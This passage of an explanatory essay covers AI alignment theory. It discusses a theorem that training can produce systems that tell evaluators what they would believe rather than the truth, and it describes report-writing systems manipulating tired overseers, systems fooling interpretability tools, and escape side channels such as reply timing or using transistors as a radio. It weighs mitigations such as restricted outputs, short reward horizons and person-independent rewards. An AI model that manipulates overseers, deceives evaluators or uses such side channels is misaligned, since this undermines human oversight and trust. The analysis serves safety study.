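The reply is persuasive. A frightening report and a well-argued one both reach an overseer as words on a screen. If the membrane is the overseer's senses, neither report breaches it, and only something like a drug would. If it is the overseer's judgement, the frightening report may breach it, but the analyst must first decide which mental processes count as judgement, the same decision they faced when choosing which nodes to permit. The commenter also concedes that real boundaries leak, so the equation would hold only approximately.

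### A theorem about honest answers

Even a perfect model of the overseer wouldn't be enough to predict with certainty how a trained system will behave, because the system may learn a goal other than its training reward. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove a result of this kind about systems that answer questions.

In one example, a system learns to predict whether code is correct, using training examples labeled by a human engineer. Because every label is right, training can't distinguish the goal of giving the true answer from the goal of giving the answer the engineer would give. The two goals lead to different answers only later, when the system evaluates code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

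The general result concerns an intended goal, U, and another goal, Ũ, that favour the same behaviour throughout training:

$$\Pi^*_U(\sigma) = \Pi^*_{\tilde U}(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

Here S is the set of training conditions and Π* is the set of best policies for each goal. An agent that pursues Ũ will behave perfectly in training, so a method that accepts any agent with perfect behaviour may produce it. If the best policies for Ũ are very bad by the standard of U under some new conditions, the agent will behave badly there. In the case of honesty, training may produce a system that says what the evaluator would believe, even if the evaluator made no mistakes during training.

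The general result also applies to manipulation, because its proof allows a system's decisions to affect its overseer. Suppose developers train a report-writing system with alert experts who reject every manipulative report. The goals "write good reports" and "win approval by any means" then lead to the same behaviour during training. If the system later works for a tired overseer, the second goal could lead it to manipulate them, and nothing in its training ruled that goal out.

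But the theorem doesn't show that every model of a person is incomplete. It assumes that developers and the AI system use the same set of variables, so it doesn't cover mental states the developers left out or concepts that differ between them and the system. It shows that training may produce the wrong goal, but not how likely this is. It applies to honesty because the paper precisely defines an honest answer as the one to which the system assigns the highest probability. To apply the result to manipulation, designers would first have to define which influence counts as bad.

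The theorem also does not rule out training methods that examine more than behaviour. Tools that interpret a system's internal workings might reveal which goal it has learned. But Ward and colleagues warn that a system whose reward depends on such a tool could have an incentive to fool it.

A stronger theorem in the same paper states that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be dishonest. This theorem does not apply to manipulation, because its proof requires that the system's answer affect its reward without changing anything else along the way, and manipulation works by changing the person who gives the reward. But the ordinary incentive argument is enough to show that if manipulation wins more approval than honest work during training, the best policy will manipulate.

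### Guarantees that need no list

Designers can also limit manipulation without knowing all the ways it could work, for example by restricting what the system can output. Yudkowsky accepts that people can contain even a superior player at noughts and crosses, because they can work through every possible game. If an AI system could send an overseer only one of two fixed messages, designers could test both on real overseers without any theory of why people responded as they did.

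This advantage disappears quickly as the system's options grow. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words. Even a system that chooses between two messages each turn could produce about 10³⁰ sequences over 100 turns. Designers would therefore have to keep the interaction short as well as simple, and would lose the explanations that make a report useful. They would also have to close side channels, such as how long the system waits before replying. Yudkowsky gives the extreme example of a program that uses its computer's transistors as a radio to reach the outside world.

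Another option is to count the system's reward over fewer steps, as MONA does. In one version of the example about Bob, the system gets −100 for first showing Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at that point, and then 100 each time it shows him more, because he has come to like them. The total is zero after two steps, so influencing Bob produces a net gain only if the reward is counted over at least three.

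But some influence brings an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now and loses the user's trust later, so a system that ignores the future has more reason to use it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of time horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. A shorter horizon can also make the system less capable, as with MONA.

The third option is to stop the reward from depending on the person at all. Every part of the person's mental state then passes the path test at once, so designers need to check for one kind of connection instead of listing emotions and weaknesses. The frozen model of a recommender's user is one example of this approach. Designers could also reward a coding system for passing automated tests they wrote in advance.

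This is the strongest of the three guarantees, but it suits only some tasks. Automated tests can check whether a program sorts a list correctly, but not whether advice helped someone through a divorce. A frozen model suits more tasks, but if it provides the reward, the system would still serve Bob's outdated preferences and gain from frightening headlines.

The connection can also return through the company's own decisions. Carroll and colleagues (2023) note that repeated retraining and adjustment can push recommenders towards long-term manipulation that raises profits, even if each round of training rewards only short-term results. If a company keeps whichever version of a coding assistant its customers use most, their moods and habits affect that choice, even though the training reward came entirely from automated tests.
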